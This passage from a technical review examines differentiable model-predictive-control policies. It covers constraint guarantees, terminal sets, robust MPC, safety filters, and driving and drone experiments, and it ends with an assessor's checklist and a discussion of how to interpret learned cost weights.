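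When the data can't identify the model, an extension of the same method keeps the model fixed and estimates how far from stationary the result might be. It samples many plausible models, computes the size of the gradient under each, and uses a value near the top of the range as a bound. In a test on steering a simulated car, training lowered the cost from 380 to 247, while the best achievable cost was 210. Because the bound applies to the size of the gradient, it can't be used to tell how much of the remaining gap a better starting point would close.

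#### Why a stationary point may not be good enough

The drifting cart example satisfies the conclusion of a theorem about small gradients, because the gradient approaches zero as b goes to minus infinity. The loss, however, stays near 0.18. Restricting b to values between −10 and 10 changes little. Training then stops at −10, which is a critical point of the restricted problem because the loss can be lowered only by moving b outside the allowed range.

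An experiment with random linear systems in *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* shows how much the search itself can matter. One version of the method trained the planner's cost and its internal model together, keeping the model within the range that the data allowed. The other always used the latest identified model and trained only the cost. Both started from a model that was off by 30% and trained for 500 iterations. The benchmark was a controller that knew the true dynamics and all future disturbances, so no real controller could match it:

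| Planner | Average excess cost over the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Before training | 815% |
| Cost and model trained together | 30% |
| Only the cost trained, with the identified model | 11% |

Training could also have selected the identified model in the first version, so that version's best possible result was at least as good as the second's. It did worse because gradient descent had more parameters to search and settled on poorer solutions. Zuliani and colleagues give the same explanation. Extra free parameters therefore help only if training can find good values for them, and a designer can check this by comparing the larger search with a simpler one that starts from the identified model.

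## Checking which constraints hold on the real system

Training improves a policy's average loss or return, but an engineer also needs to know whether the machine will respect its limits. In a differentiable MPC policy the limits appear explicitly in the inner problem. Whether they also hold on the real machine depends on what each claim rests on:

| Claim | What it rests on | What can break it |
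|---|---|---|
| Actions stay within their bounds | The solver returns a permitted action and nothing changes it afterwards | Exploration noise, a solver that stops early |
| Predicted states meet their limits | The solver converges with zero slack | Positive slack |
| Real states meet their limits over the next few steps | The model also predicts the motion accurately | Model mismatch, wrong maps or sensor readings |
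| Real states meet their limits at all later times | The inner problem also has recursive feasibility | A short horizon without a terminal constraint |
| Limits hold despite disturbances | The design covers every disturbance that occurs | A disturbance larger than the design assumed |
| Violations are rare | Tests on representative cases | Cases unlike the tests |

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues against giving the same unqualified safety label to formal results about a simplified model, results that hold under bounded disturbances, and successful hardware tests.

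### Action bounds

Enforcing the action bounds doesn't require a model of the machine, because the solver chooses the cart's push from the permitted range. If the solver stops early and the push slightly exceeds that range, clipping corrects it.

The planner no longer guarantees the bound if anything changes the action after the planner outputs it, as PPO's exploration noise does during training. The bound then holds only if the simulator or the motor enforces it.

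A generic network with a clipped output meets the same bounds, but the planner also takes them into account when it plans. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 3 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². A controller that ignores the limit might wait until the wall is 1.5 m away, since braking at 3 m/s² would stop the car in that distance. Clipping reduces the braking to 1 m/s², and the car hits the wall at 2.4 m/s. A planner that includes the limit brakes earlier, provided its horizon is long enough. A network can also learn to brake earlier if its output is clipped during training.

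### When a plan exists but a crash is certain

State constraints apply to predicted states within the horizon, and a short horizon can hide a crash even when the model is perfect. Take the same car with a planner that looks one second ahead and requires the car to stay in front of the wall. Stopping from 3 m/s takes

3²/(2·1) = 4.5 m

During one second of full braking, the car travels only 2.5 m and slows to 2 m/s. The planner therefore has a valid plan whenever the wall is at least 2.5 m away:

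| Distance to the wall | Can the car stop in time? | Does a valid plan exist? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4.5 m | Yes | Yes |
| Between 2.5 and 4.5 m | No | Yes |
| Less than 2.5 m | No | No |

At 4 m from the wall, the plan doesn't have to include braking, because a second at constant speed ends 1 m short of the wall. But even full braking from 4 m would end in a collision at 1 m/s. If the car is still travelling at 3 m/s when the wall is 2.5 m away, it will hit the wall at 2 m/s even under full braking. Slack lets the solver return full braking instead of an error, but the braking starts 2 m too late to prevent the collision.

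*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* explains that some states satisfy every constraint now but lead to a later violation whatever action the controller takes. Safety over time therefore requires an invariant set, a set of states that the controller can always keep the system inside.

#### Adding a terminal constraint

For the car, the invariant set contains every state from which full braking stops it in time. The terminal constraint requires the plan to end in that set:

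remaining distance ≥ (final speed)²/2

From 3 m/s, the car travels 2.5 m during one second of full braking and is still moving at 2 m/s, so it needs another 2 m to stop. A plan now exists only if the wall is at least 4.5 m away, which is exactly when the car can stop in time. The constraint starts to affect the plan when the wall is 7.5 m away, because the car travels 3 m in a second at constant speed and then needs 4.5 m to stop.

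This restores recursive feasibility. If the planner has a valid plan and applies its first action, the rest of that plan is still available at the next step, and adding one more step of full braking keeps its end inside the invariant set. A valid plan therefore exists at every later step.

A single formula describes the car's invariant set, but *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) notes that such sets are often hard to construct for complex nonlinear systems.

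#### Weaker brakes than the model assumes

The argument also depends on the car moving as the model predicts. If the real brakes achieve only 0.8 m/s², stopping takes 5.6 m. A planner that still uses 1 m/s² can delay braking until the wall is 4.5 m away, and the car then hits it at 1.3 m/s.

Recursive feasibility fails after 0.1 seconds of braking. The car is then travelling at 2.92 m/s and is 4.20 m from the wall, but the terminal constraint requires 4.26 m, so the planner has no valid plan, although it had one at the previous step.

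To fix this case, the planner has to assume 0.8 m/s² both within its one-second horizon and in the terminal constraint, which makes it brake about 1.1 m earlier. If only the terminal constraint changed, the planner would still accept a wall 5 m away. On a road where the brakes achieve only 0.7 m/s², stopping takes 6.4 m and the guarantee fails again. A braking coefficient tuned on the imitation loss is also a poor choice for the terminal constraint, because a wrong model can imitate well.

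### Robust MPC

Robust MPC plans for every disturbance in a chosen set instead of for a single predicted outcome. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, combine it with reinforcement learning. Their planner uses a linear model with an unknown error w:

next state = A·s + B·a + b + w, with w in a set W

Here, s is the state and a is the action. The set W has to cover everything the model leaves out, including wind gusts and any nonlinearity in the real dynamics.

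Suppose the cart has b = 1 and something may bump it by up to 0.1 at every step. It must never pass the mark, so the gap must stay at or above zero. If the bumps simply added up, a plan of ten steps would need a safety margin of 1. But the controller can respond to each bump, and robust MPC takes this into account by assuming a simple correction. Say that the correction removes half of the current error. The largest possible error then follows

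new error = 0.5·(old error) + 0.1

which gives 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, and never exceeds 0.2. The planner therefore requires a predicted gap of at least 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. The correction also uses some of the motor's force, so the second planned push has to stay within ±0.95, and pushes far ahead within ±0.9. This is constraint tightening.

The correction must keep the system inside the terminal set under every disturbance in W, so that set needs a similar margin. Zanon and Gros then rely on the standard theorem that if a plan exists at the start and every real error lies in W, a plan exists at every later step and the real system always meets its constraints.

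#### What learning must leave intact

The theorem holds for fixed parameters. Zanon and Gros list what has to remain true when training changes them:

- The quadratic cost weights must stay positive definite, so that the inner problem is easy to solve. The safety argument doesn't otherwise depend on the cost, so training can reshape it freely.
- The set W may change shape, but it must contain every error observed so far. Zanon and Gros call this the safe-design constraint, and each learning step must satisfy it.
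- A change to A or B changes the errors too, so the program must recompute them from every recorded transition. A change to b only shifts them all by the same amount.
- The assumed correction may change, but the safety margins and the terminal set then need recomputing. In Zanon and Gros's partly optimised code, computing the margins took about twice as long as solving the planning problem.
- A valid plan must still exist after the update. If it doesn't, training can reject the update or take a smaller step.

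Exploration must also respect the constraints. Zanon and Gros put the randomness inside the planner, for example by adding a random linear term to the cost of the first action. The solver then returns an unusual action that still meets every tightened constraint. But this kind of exploration can bias policy-gradient estimates.

In one simulation, the planner represented W with a four-sided shape, which couldn't fit closely everywhere because the smallest convex set around the observed errors had 28 sides. When the target moved to one edge of the permitted region, training tightened the shape on the side that mattered there. This reduced the safety margin and let the system operate closer to its target. Training can therefore make a robust planner less conservative while keeping the safe-design constraint.

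#### Why data can't make the set certain

A finite set of measurements cannot prove that W contains every future error without further assumptions about the system. Zanon and Gros define η as the probability, given the data, that W covers everything that can happen. The chance that the system ever violates a constraint is then at most 1 − η. They acknowledge that η is generally difficult to compute, so engineers can use the theorem to see what safety depends on but can rarely get a usable number from it.

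When a new error falls outside W, the method immediately enlarges the set. This widens the constraint margins, which can leave no valid plan from the current state, so the planner needs slack on its state constraints, with a penalty high enough to be exact. The guarantee does not hold until a valid plan exists again.

### Explicit constraints in simulated driving

Most differentiable MPC policies have neither a robust design nor a terminal constraint. The study by Hartmann and Naghizadeh shows how much explicit constraints can achieve without either.

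They trained two neural teachers with PPO in PufferDrive, a fast driving simulator, using self-play, in which the policy controls the other cars as well. The small teacher has four layers of 512 units and trained for 1.1 billion steps. The large one has four layers of 1,024 units and trained for 7.9 billion. Three kinds of student then learned to copy each teacher with DAgger:

- a network with a new output layer
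- a planner with action bounds but no state constraints
- a planner with action bounds, road limits and limits around other vehicles.

All students kept the teacher's earlier layers. Hartmann and Naghizadeh trained nine of each kind from different random seeds and tested them on 1,000 scenes from CARLA, 3,645 from nuPlan and 1,000 from Waymo. The teachers had trained on CARLA and nuPlan maps and the students only on CARLA maps, so the Waymo scenes were new to all of them. The table gives the average failure rate per vehicle, which is the collision rate plus the off-road rate:

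| Teacher | Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Teacher | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.298 |
| | Network | 0.226 | 0.205 | 0.299 |
| | Planner, action bounds only | 0.224 | 0.220 | 0.280 |
| | Planner, all constraints | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Large | Teacher | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| | Network | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| | Planner, action bounds only | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.059 |
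| | Planner, all constraints | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

The standard errors of the students' averages are at most 0.008 for the small size and 0.003 for the large one. Each teacher is a single policy, so its figures have no standard error.

The constrained planner clearly improved on the small teacher in CARLA and Waymo and tied with it in nuPlan. It improved on the large teacher in nuPlan and Waymo and tied with it in CARLA. The number of goals reached hardly changed, so the planners did not become safer by standing still. Hartmann and Naghizadeh suggest that the constraints help when they are better than the teacher's driving, which would explain why they add little to a strong teacher on familiar maps.

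The planner with only action bounds did about as well as the network, so planning alone did not reduce failures in this study. The gains most likely came from the road and vehicle constraints, though the two planners also scaled their cost weights differently, which may explain part of the difference.

#### Why constrained cars still crash

The constrained student of the small teacher still had a failure rate of 0.180. Several features of the planner could explain this:

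- The state constraints have slack, and those for other vehicles cover only the nearest four and assume constant velocity.
- The ellipse around another vehicle covers both cars fully only when they point the same way. In crossing traffic, it covers them approximately.
- The horizon is one second and has no terminal constraint, as in the braking example.
- The solver runs a fixed number of iterations, which may not be enough in hard cases.

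The study doesn't measure how much each of these contributed. Logging the slack before each crash would be a good start, because zero slack would point to wrong predictions or a solver that had not converged.

The test conditions also favoured the constraints. The simulator moved the cars with the same equations as the planner, and the road limits came from exact map data. On the unfamiliar Waymo scenes, the off-road rate was 0.035 for the large teacher and 0.025 for the constrained student. The constraints were built from exact maps of these roads, even though the roads were new to the network. On a real car, the map would contain errors too.

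Hartmann and Naghizadeh argue that constraints from a separate vision system would add redundancy. This requires the vision system to be independent of the planner. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a safety mechanism can fail at the same moment as the planner if they share a faulty camera or map.

#### What the constraints cost to train

According to the abstract, distillation takes at most 30% of the teacher's training time, but this holds only for the large teacher. That teacher trained for 11.4 hours, and its constrained student took another 2.0 to 3.3 hours on one GPU. The small teacher trained in about an hour, and its constrained student took 2.8 to 4.7 hours. Each training label for a constrained planner took eight to ten times as long as one for a network. The method therefore makes most sense for a policy that already took a long time to train.

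### State constraints in reinforcement learning

*AC-SMPC* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner with state constraints by reinforcement learning. The robot has a five-sided outline and must pass through narrow corridors with moving obstacles. For each obstacle and time step, the program draws a straight line separating the robot from the obstacle, and the planner must keep all the robot's corners on the correct side of that line and inside the walls. The actuator limits are hard, while the state constraints have slack with a quadratic penalty and a maximum value.

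The planner plans 1.6 seconds ahead. At its top speed of 2.2 m/s, the robot can stop in 0.44 seconds and about half a metre, so it can stop within the part of the path that the planner has already checked. When the obstacles are fixed walls, it therefore avoids the braking car's problem even without a terminal constraint. A moving obstacle can still hit the stopped robot.

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the planner to see what each contributed:

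| Version | Reached the goal | Hit something or left the area | Solver found no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision penalty instead of constraints | 0 of 20 | 20 | Not reported |
| Hard constraints without slack | 6 of 20 | 0 | 14 |

The penalty version shows how badly a soft cost can perform in a tight space, but Wu and colleagues report only one such version, and a better-tuned penalty might do better. The version without slack never hit anything but often had no plan to follow. Linear approximations of the constraints can contradict each other even when the robot has room to pass.

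A separate test shows that a collision constraint protects only the shape used to model the robot. With a rectangle slightly smaller than the robot, the planner collided in three of four scenarios. With a larger rectangle, it had no collisions but reached the goal in only two. With the robot's exact outline, it succeeded in all four, with at least 5.4 cm of clearance.

The planner received the obstacles' future positions over its whole horizon, a strong assumption. Wu and colleagues also ran it on a real robot, with two obstacle robots that shared their estimated positions. A complete control update took 184.6 milliseconds on average, close to the 200-millisecond control period used in the simulations. The average does not show how long the slowest updates took.

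### Safety filters

A safety filter can add state constraints to a generic network by checking each action the network proposes and changing it if necessary. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a filter consists of a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a rule for intervening.

For the braking car, the monitor can compute whether the car could still stop after the proposed action, and the fallback is full braking. This filter gives a generic network the same guarantee that the terminal constraint gives the planner, so a policy doesn't have to plan to have recursive feasibility. Both guarantees fail if the brakes achieve only 0.8 m/s².

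A predictive safety filter is a form of MPC. At every step, it looks for a plan that reaches a terminal safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. A differentiable MPC policy instead minimises a task cost over the horizon.

This can make a filter abrupt. If a network keeps outputting 3 m/s, the filter does not act until the wall is 4.5 m away, and then it must brake fully. A planner with a longer horizon and a cost on hard braking can start braking 7.5 m from the wall and slow down at 0.6 m/s². *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* also warns of erratic motion when a policy repeatedly pushes a switching filter to its boundary.

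Safety filters also benefit from accounting for future corrections. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of these corrections to a filter. In a collision-avoidance task with 100 new starting positions, this reduced the total intervention cost by about 50% compared with conventional filtering.

#### Exact predictions are not enough

A filter has to find a safe alternative as well as recognise danger. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter on robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The filter made its predictions with an exact simulator, so it had no model mismatch. It raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one combination, the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of the episodes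 were still unsafe.

Some filters learn their safety rule from data, which adds another assumption. *FAITH* (2026) proves a result for a perfect filter and states that the result doesn't guarantee anything about the learned filter the robot uses. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) verifies a learned rule mathematically, but for a neural approximation of the system, so the proof applies to the real system only as far as the approximation is accurate.

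#### Training with the filter or adding it later

A filter's main practical advantage over a planner is that it can be added to a finished policy, though how well this works varies. Hartmann and Naghizadeh's planner failed far more often when its road and vehicle limits were added only after training.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) tests a layer that limits the acceleration a network can command for drones in narrow mazes. With the smallest training set, policies trained with the layer reached the goal 102 times, compared with 60 when the layer was added after training. With more data, adding the layer after training led to more arrivals than training with it. One explanation is that a well-trained network needs fewer corrections, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

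*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) points out that when a filter intervenes often during training, the actions the policy proposes differ from those the machine carries out. The learning method may then credit the wrong action. To reduce this mismatch, the paper adds a loss that moves the proposals closer to the filtered actions. A differentiable MPC policy avoids most of the mismatch because the gradient already passes through the constrained problem.

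### Predictive control trained with penalties

Differentiable predictive control (DPC) does the planning during training. It simulates a policy over a finite horizon, adds penalties for broken constraints to the cost, and differentiates the total through the model. The trained policy needs no solver, so it runs fast on small computers.

*SD-DPC* (Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa, 2026) uses this method to learn control laws with only a few terms. It clips each action to its bounds, so the action limits hold by construction. The simulations include the clip, so the policy can learn to anticipate those limits, much as a planner does. State constraints appear only as penalties. The policies satisfied them in almost all test scenarios on three benchmarks, which is good evidence but not a guarantee.

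Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa also prove a bound on how far the real trajectory can drift from the simulated one. For an unchanged policy, it is

difference after t steps ≤ δ·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1))

where δ is the largest one-step model error and a measures how strongly the controlled system can amplify a difference. If the simulated run keeps a large enough margin from every limit, the real run stays within the limits too.

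With δ = 0.01 and a = 0.9, the difference never exceeds 0.1. With a = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50, which is useless for most purposes. Computing the bound also requires a known limit on the model error, as robust MPC does.

#### Turning test runs into a probability

A designer who can't prove that a constraint always holds can estimate how often it fails. If n independent random runs contain no violation, then with 95% confidence the true violation rate is below

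1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AC-SMPC's 20 successful runs, even if fully independent, are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 14%, or about one run in seven. Showing a violation rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 independent runs without a violation. These bounds apply only to starting states, obstacles and disturbances drawn in the same way as in the test.

It also matters whether a probability applies to each step or to a whole run. If a planner meets its limits with 99% probability at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. A limit on the average over many runs gives an even weaker guarantee. *Physical AI* notes that constraints on expected cost can't provide guarantees for individual actions.

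### A checklist for an assessor

1. List every limit and write beside it whether it applies to actions, predicted states or measured states.
2. Record the action at the motor and compare it with the bound. Look for noise, smoothing or another controller between the planner and the motor.
3. Log the slack, the solver's remaining error and every failed solve. Re-solve the cases with positive slack using hard constraints.
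4. Calculate the longest stopping time and distance the machine could need. If either exceeds what the planner covers, ask for a terminal constraint.
5. Find out which numbers in the terminal constraint and the safety margins came from training, and check that someone recomputed both after the last update.
6. Measure one-step prediction errors on the real machine. Compare the largest with the error the design can tolerate.
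7. Repeat the tests with weaker actuators, for instance with 20% less braking.
8. Trace where the positions of walls, roads and obstacles come from. Corrupt that source and see whether the network and the constraints fail together.
9. Compare the outline in the constraints with the machine's actual outline, including any load it carries.
10. Measure the slowest control update, and find out what the machine does when a plan arrives late or not at all.
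11. Give a generic network a safety filter with the same model and the same maps, and run both policies on the same cases.
12. Test the exact version that will go into service. In the driving study, the failure rate of one planner without state constraints jumped from 0.063 to 0.205 between two consecutive checks during training.
13. Report the number of independent runs next to every violation rate.

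## Testing predictability and behaviour outside the training conditions

A machine can respect all its limits and still do something nobody expected. Advocates of differentiable MPC policies claim that people can foresee what such a policy will do. This claim covers several properties, and a policy can have one without the others, so each needs its own test:

| Property | Test | What a generic network offers |
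|---|---|---|
| Readable plans: an engineer can see the plan before the machine carries it out | Compare predicted with measured trajectories | No plan, though an engineer can simulate the policy |
| Interpretable parameters: each learned number means what its name suggests | Compare physical constants with known values; change one weight and check the effect | Thousands of weights with no individual meaning |
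| Steady behaviour: a small change in conditions changes the behaviour only slightly | Vary the wind, mass, friction and starting position | Possibly the same property, with the same test |

For example, a car that can pass an obstacle on either side may have a clear plan at every moment and still switch to passing on the other side after a small gust of wind.

### Comparing plans with measured trajectories

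The basic test is to save every plan and later compare its predicted states with the measured ones, separately for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Some error is normal even with a perfect model, because the controller replans instead of carrying out the saved plan. For example, the two-step cart planner starts from a gap of 1.5 and predicts gaps of 0.6 and then 0.3, but the second gap is actually 0.24 because the planner replans after the first push.

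Model error and replanning can partly cancel out. Suppose the wheels slip, so that one unit of push moves the cart by only 0.8, while the model still has b = 1. The cart pushes 0.9, reaches a gap of 0.78 instead of 0.6, and then pushes 0.468 instead of the planned 0.3:

| Source | Gap after two steps |
|---|---|
| Saved plan | 0.300 |
| Model, given the pushes the cart really made | 0.132 |
| Real cart | 0.406 |

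The saved plan is off by 0.106, but the model is off by 0.274 when given the real pushes. The harder second push offset more than half of the model's error. An operator who watches plans on a screen needs to know the plan's error, while an engineer who relies on a state constraint needs to know the model's error.

The sign of the errors also matters, because errors that keep the same sign can reveal a constant force missing from the model. Suppose such a force moves the one-step cart back by 0.1 at every step. The cart comes to rest at a gap of 0.2, where its push of 0.1 balances the force. At every step the planner predicts that the gap will shrink to 0.1, but it stays at 0.2. Replanning doesn't correct a permanent error like this. A designer can estimate the force from the repeated errors and add it to the model, which halves the remaining gap in this example.

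*LoL-NMPC* (2025) attributes the difficulty fast drones have in following a planned trajectory to actuator response, errors in the propulsion and aerodynamic models, and delays in estimating the state and computing the control. These causes tend to produce different tracking errors. A delay shifts the flown trajectory in time, the error from an inaccurate aerodynamic model usually grows with speed, and a slow actuator causes errors just after abrupt commands.

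The measured state can be wrong too. He et al. train their drone policy to reduce the one-step prediction error, and a neural network supplies the "measured" state by removing noise from motion-sensor readings. Training also adjusts this network, so the prediction error could shrink only because the network has learned to agree with the model. In simulation, they could check the estimates against the drone's true orientation. From a starting tilt of 20°, the estimation error was 0.0070 radians with joint training, 0.0073 with a separately trained network and 0.0084 with a conventional method, so joint training had made the estimates slightly more accurate. On a real machine, this check needs an independent measurement, such as motion capture.

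A plan can be accurate but too short to help a person predict much of what the policy will do. The racing drone of Romero and colleagues plans two steps ahead. If each step lasts as long as the drone's 20-millisecond control period, the plan covers 40 milliseconds, in which a drone at 20 m/s moves 80 centimetres. To predict how it will fly through the next gate, an engineer has to simulate the whole policy step by step, including the cost map and every new plan. An engineer could do the same with a generic network, so the planner doesn't make the policy any easier to predict over that distance.

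### Drone flights from unfamiliar starting points

Romero and colleagues tested their planner outside its training conditions and compared it with a generic network and a conventional MPC that tracks a precomputed time-optimal trajectory. Both learned policies trained in a simple simulator, and all three controllers then flew in one with more realistic aerodynamics. Training flights began within a one-metre cube, while test flights on the horizontal and vertical tracks began within a three-metre cube. Each controller flew each of these tracks 10,000 times.

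The table gives success rates and average speeds:

| Test | Planner with learned cost | Generic network | Tracking MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal track | 90.37%, 6.51 m/s | 74.78%, 7.74 m/s | 64.94%, 4.15 m/s |
| Vertical track | 64.47%, 10.05 m/s | 53.61%, 10.56 m/s | 72.27%, 4.25 m/s |
| Vertical flight with a gust | 83.33%, 10.76 m/s | 6.5%, 10.67 m/s | 0%, 6.44 m/s |

With 10,000 flights, the random choice of starting points changes a success rate by only about one percentage point. Differences between training runs could matter more, and repeating the test with several separately trained policies would measure them.

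On the horizontal track, the planner succeeded more often than the network but flew 16% slower. Its lower speed may explain part of this advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because the tracking MPC flew even slower and had the lowest success rate. A fairer test would train the planner and the network to fly at the same speed.

#### Where the tracking MPC won

On the vertical track, the tracking MPC succeeded in 72.27% of flights, about eight percentage points more than the planner. According to Romero and colleagues, the tracking MPC couldn't follow the flip needed for the fastest descent. Instead, it cut thrust to almost zero and let the drone fall, which was slower but safer.

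The planner averaged more than twice the speed of the tracking MPC. For a race, the extra speed outweighs a few more crashes, but for an inspection flight the tracking MPC would be the better choice. Neither is reliable from such scattered starting points, since even the tracking MPC failed in more than a quarter of its flights. It might have done better if its reference trajectory had been recomputed for each starting point.

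#### An unseen gust

In the gust test, a constant force of 11.5 newtons, 1.5 times the drone's weight, pushed on the drone between 10 and 8 metres above the ground. Neither learned policy had been trained with wind. The planner completed 83.33% of its flights, compared with 6.5% for the network and none for the tracking MPC.

The planner's success rate was higher with the gust than without it. A gust is unlikely to make the course easier, so the starting points were probably less scattered in this test. The success rates can therefore be compared between controllers within this test, but not with those in the row above.

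The test was also harder for slow controllers because the gust covered a fixed two-metre range of heights. A drone crossing that range at 10 m/s spends 0.2 seconds in the gust, which changes its velocity by about 3 m/s. At 5 m/s, it spends twice as long there and its velocity changes by about 6 m/s. This may have contributed to the tracking MPC's failure. The network flew at nearly the same speed as the planner, so the difference between their results is the strongest evidence for planning in these experiments.

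Neither policy measures the wind, but both observe the drone's velocity and orientation as the gust changes them. The planner then computes its commands from equations of motion that still hold in the unfamiliar state, whereas the network has to extrapolate from its training data. This advantage is limited because the planner's cost map also has to extrapolate. Testing gusts of different strengths and directions would show where each policy starts to fail.

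He and colleagues ran such a series in simulation with a hovering drone. Their network, trained with PPO in winds of up to 10 m/s, lost control at 15 m/s. The planner had not trained in a range of winds, but it stayed stable at 20 m/s. It lost control at the next speed tested, which was 45 m/s for a brief gust and 35 m/s for a wind lasting 0.3 seconds. Wind force grows with the square of its speed, so a 20 m/s wind pushes four times as hard as a 10 m/s wind.

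However, the network was a weak baseline. After a 10 m/s gust, which was within its training range, it settled with an attitude error of 1.4°, compared with 0.13° for the planner. An ordinary MPC with fixed parameters and a conventional sensor filter also withstood the 20 m/s gust, with an error of 0.19° compared with the trained planner's 0.14°. Most of the robustness therefore came from planning with a good physical model, and training made the control more precise.

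### Changed physics and real flights

Romero and colleagues also changed the drone after training. On the SplitS track, they increased its mass by up to 27%, varied its inertia by up to 80% in either direction, and changed its rotation-rate limits by up to 40%. Each policy flew from 64 starting points within a half-metre cube. The planner tolerated these changes better than the network.

They attribute this to the dynamics model inside the planner, which they say allows it to adjust without retraining. Whether that explanation holds depends on whether the planner's model received the new mass. If it did, the planner had information that the network lacked. This is still a practical advantage, because an operator can weigh a new payload and enter the number, while a generic network has no input for it. If the model kept the old mass, the planner coped with a wrong model by replanning, and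 its advantage needs another explanation. Running the planner with the old mass and again with the new one would separate these effects.

On a real drone, the planner flew two tracks at up to 21 m/s without any further training. Romero and colleagues compared it with the network on SplitS:

| Setting | Planner | Generic network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with nominal dynamics | 5.13 s per lap, 100% success | 5.09 s per lap, 100% success |
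| Realistic simulator | 5.24 s, 100% | 5.18 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 5.40 s, 87.5% | 5.39 s, 85.7% |

The success rates on the real drone are consistent with one failure in eight flights for the planner and one in seven for the network. Moving from the nominal simulator to the real drone added 0.27 seconds to the planner's lap and 0.30 seconds to the network's. Under ordinary conditions, therefore, the built-in physics made almost no difference to how well the policy transferred to reality.

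The gusts and the changes in mass, inertia and rotation limits were all simulated, so the planner's greater robustness still needs to be confirmed on hardware. Romero and colleagues also trained a new policy for every track, so their results don't show how well any of these policies would fly an unfamiliar one. Hartmann and Naghizadeh did test unfamiliar roads in simulated driving, and the planner clearly beat the network only when it had explicit state constraints.

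### A full-size car on a wet track

Zhang and colleagues tested a learned planner on hardware in conditions that its model did not include. They drove a Lexus LC 500 around an oval course with a puddle at the entry or exit of a corner. The planner's model assumed dry friction throughout. They compared their learned cost weights with hand-tuned fixed weights, with two runs per controller for each puddle position:

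| Measure | Learned weights | Hand-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Largest sideslip in a run | 3.5–4.2° | 35–169° |
| Largest yaw rate in a run | 0.77–0.85 rad/s | 1.59–1.74 rad/s |
| Time over the 100 m section with the puddle | 6 s | 8 s on average, for completed passes |

Sideslip is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. Yaw rate is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. With hand-tuned weights, the car spun in every run. With learned weights, it was just as fast on the dry approach, braked earlier for the corner and got through the wet section sooner, so slower driving alone doesn't explain why it avoided spinning.

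If the two controllers were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that all four failures were the hand-tuned controller's, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the runs were independent. But four successes don't establish a high success rate, because at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 47%. The four successful runs included 12 passes through a puddle, but passes in the same run share the same car, tyres and weather, so they provide less evidence than 12 separate runs would.

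In every simulated training episode, Zhang and colleagues varied the dry friction by about 10% in either direction and placed a puddle at a random point on the track, with the friction coefficient falling from about 1 to 0.6 at the puddle's centre. The test on a real car shows that this training carried over from simulation, which is a valuable result, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle a hazard missing from training, such as ice or a damaged tyre.

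The test didn't include a network policy that drove the car without a planner, so it can't show whether the planner was necessary. Such a network, trained on the same random puddles, might also have succeeded. A planner with fixed weights chosen for wet roads would be another useful comparison, because the hand-tuned controller had no comparable preparation.

### What the learned numbers mean

Physical constants are the easiest parameters to check, because one can measure them separately. In a simulation with the correct equations of motion, He and colleagues started training with values for the drone's mass and moment of inertia that were 50% off. Training reduced the error to below 1.7% for the mass and below 3.5% for the moment of inertia. If the equations leave something out, training may shift a constant to compensate, so a model that imitates well can still have the wrong mass.

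An engineer can check cost weights against something else the policy has learned, since there are no true values to compare them with. Romero and colleagues used the critic. In theory, the cost of the plan's last step should reflect the critic's estimate of everything that follows it. Near a given state, a parabola can approximate that estimate. The parabola's curvature should match the quadratic cost weights and its slope the linear ones, apart from sign and scale.

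The plan's last step contains a state and an action, while the critic evaluates the state that results from them. The required curvature is therefore

[A B]ᵀ · V″ · [A B]

where V″ is the Hessian of the critic, the matrix of its second derivatives, and A and B describe how the next state responds to the current state and action. The formula ignores any curvature of the dynamics. For the cart, it gives a weight on the gap, a weight on the push and a weight on their product. Romero and colleagues' diagonal cost has no such product terms, so an exact match is generally impossible.

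In the hovering experiment, a linear layer predicted the last-step cost from the critic's derivatives. The control with random data shows that the layer hadn't just memorised its examples, but the cost weights and the critic's curvature could still be correlated simply because both depend on the drone's state. If both rise with speed, for example, a linear layer can predict one from the other even if the planner's cost is unrelated to long-term value.

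Repeating the fit with an untrained critic at the same states would test this explanation. A stricter test would be to compute the last-step cost directly from the formula, without the fit, and fly the drone with it. If the drone flew as well as before, the learned cost would have the meaning the theory gives it.

#### An opaque network in front of a readable planner

Even when the cost at one moment is meaningful, an engineer can't predict the next one from it, because the cost map that sets it is a generic network whose individual weights nobody can read. In Zhang and colleagues' racing comparison, the network's 17 outputs are easy to log and plot, so an engineer can see how the network influences the planner, but not why it produced those outputs.

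Limits on the outputs help only if they are narrow. If r could vary as widely as the coefficients in Romero and colleagues' cost map, the one-step cart with b = q = 1 and a gap of 1.5 could push with anything from full strength to almost zero force. An assessor can record each output's range during training and have the controller raise an alarm when an output leaves that range. Plotting the weights while changing one observation at a time also reveals where they jump suddenly.

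#### Weights that compensate for the model

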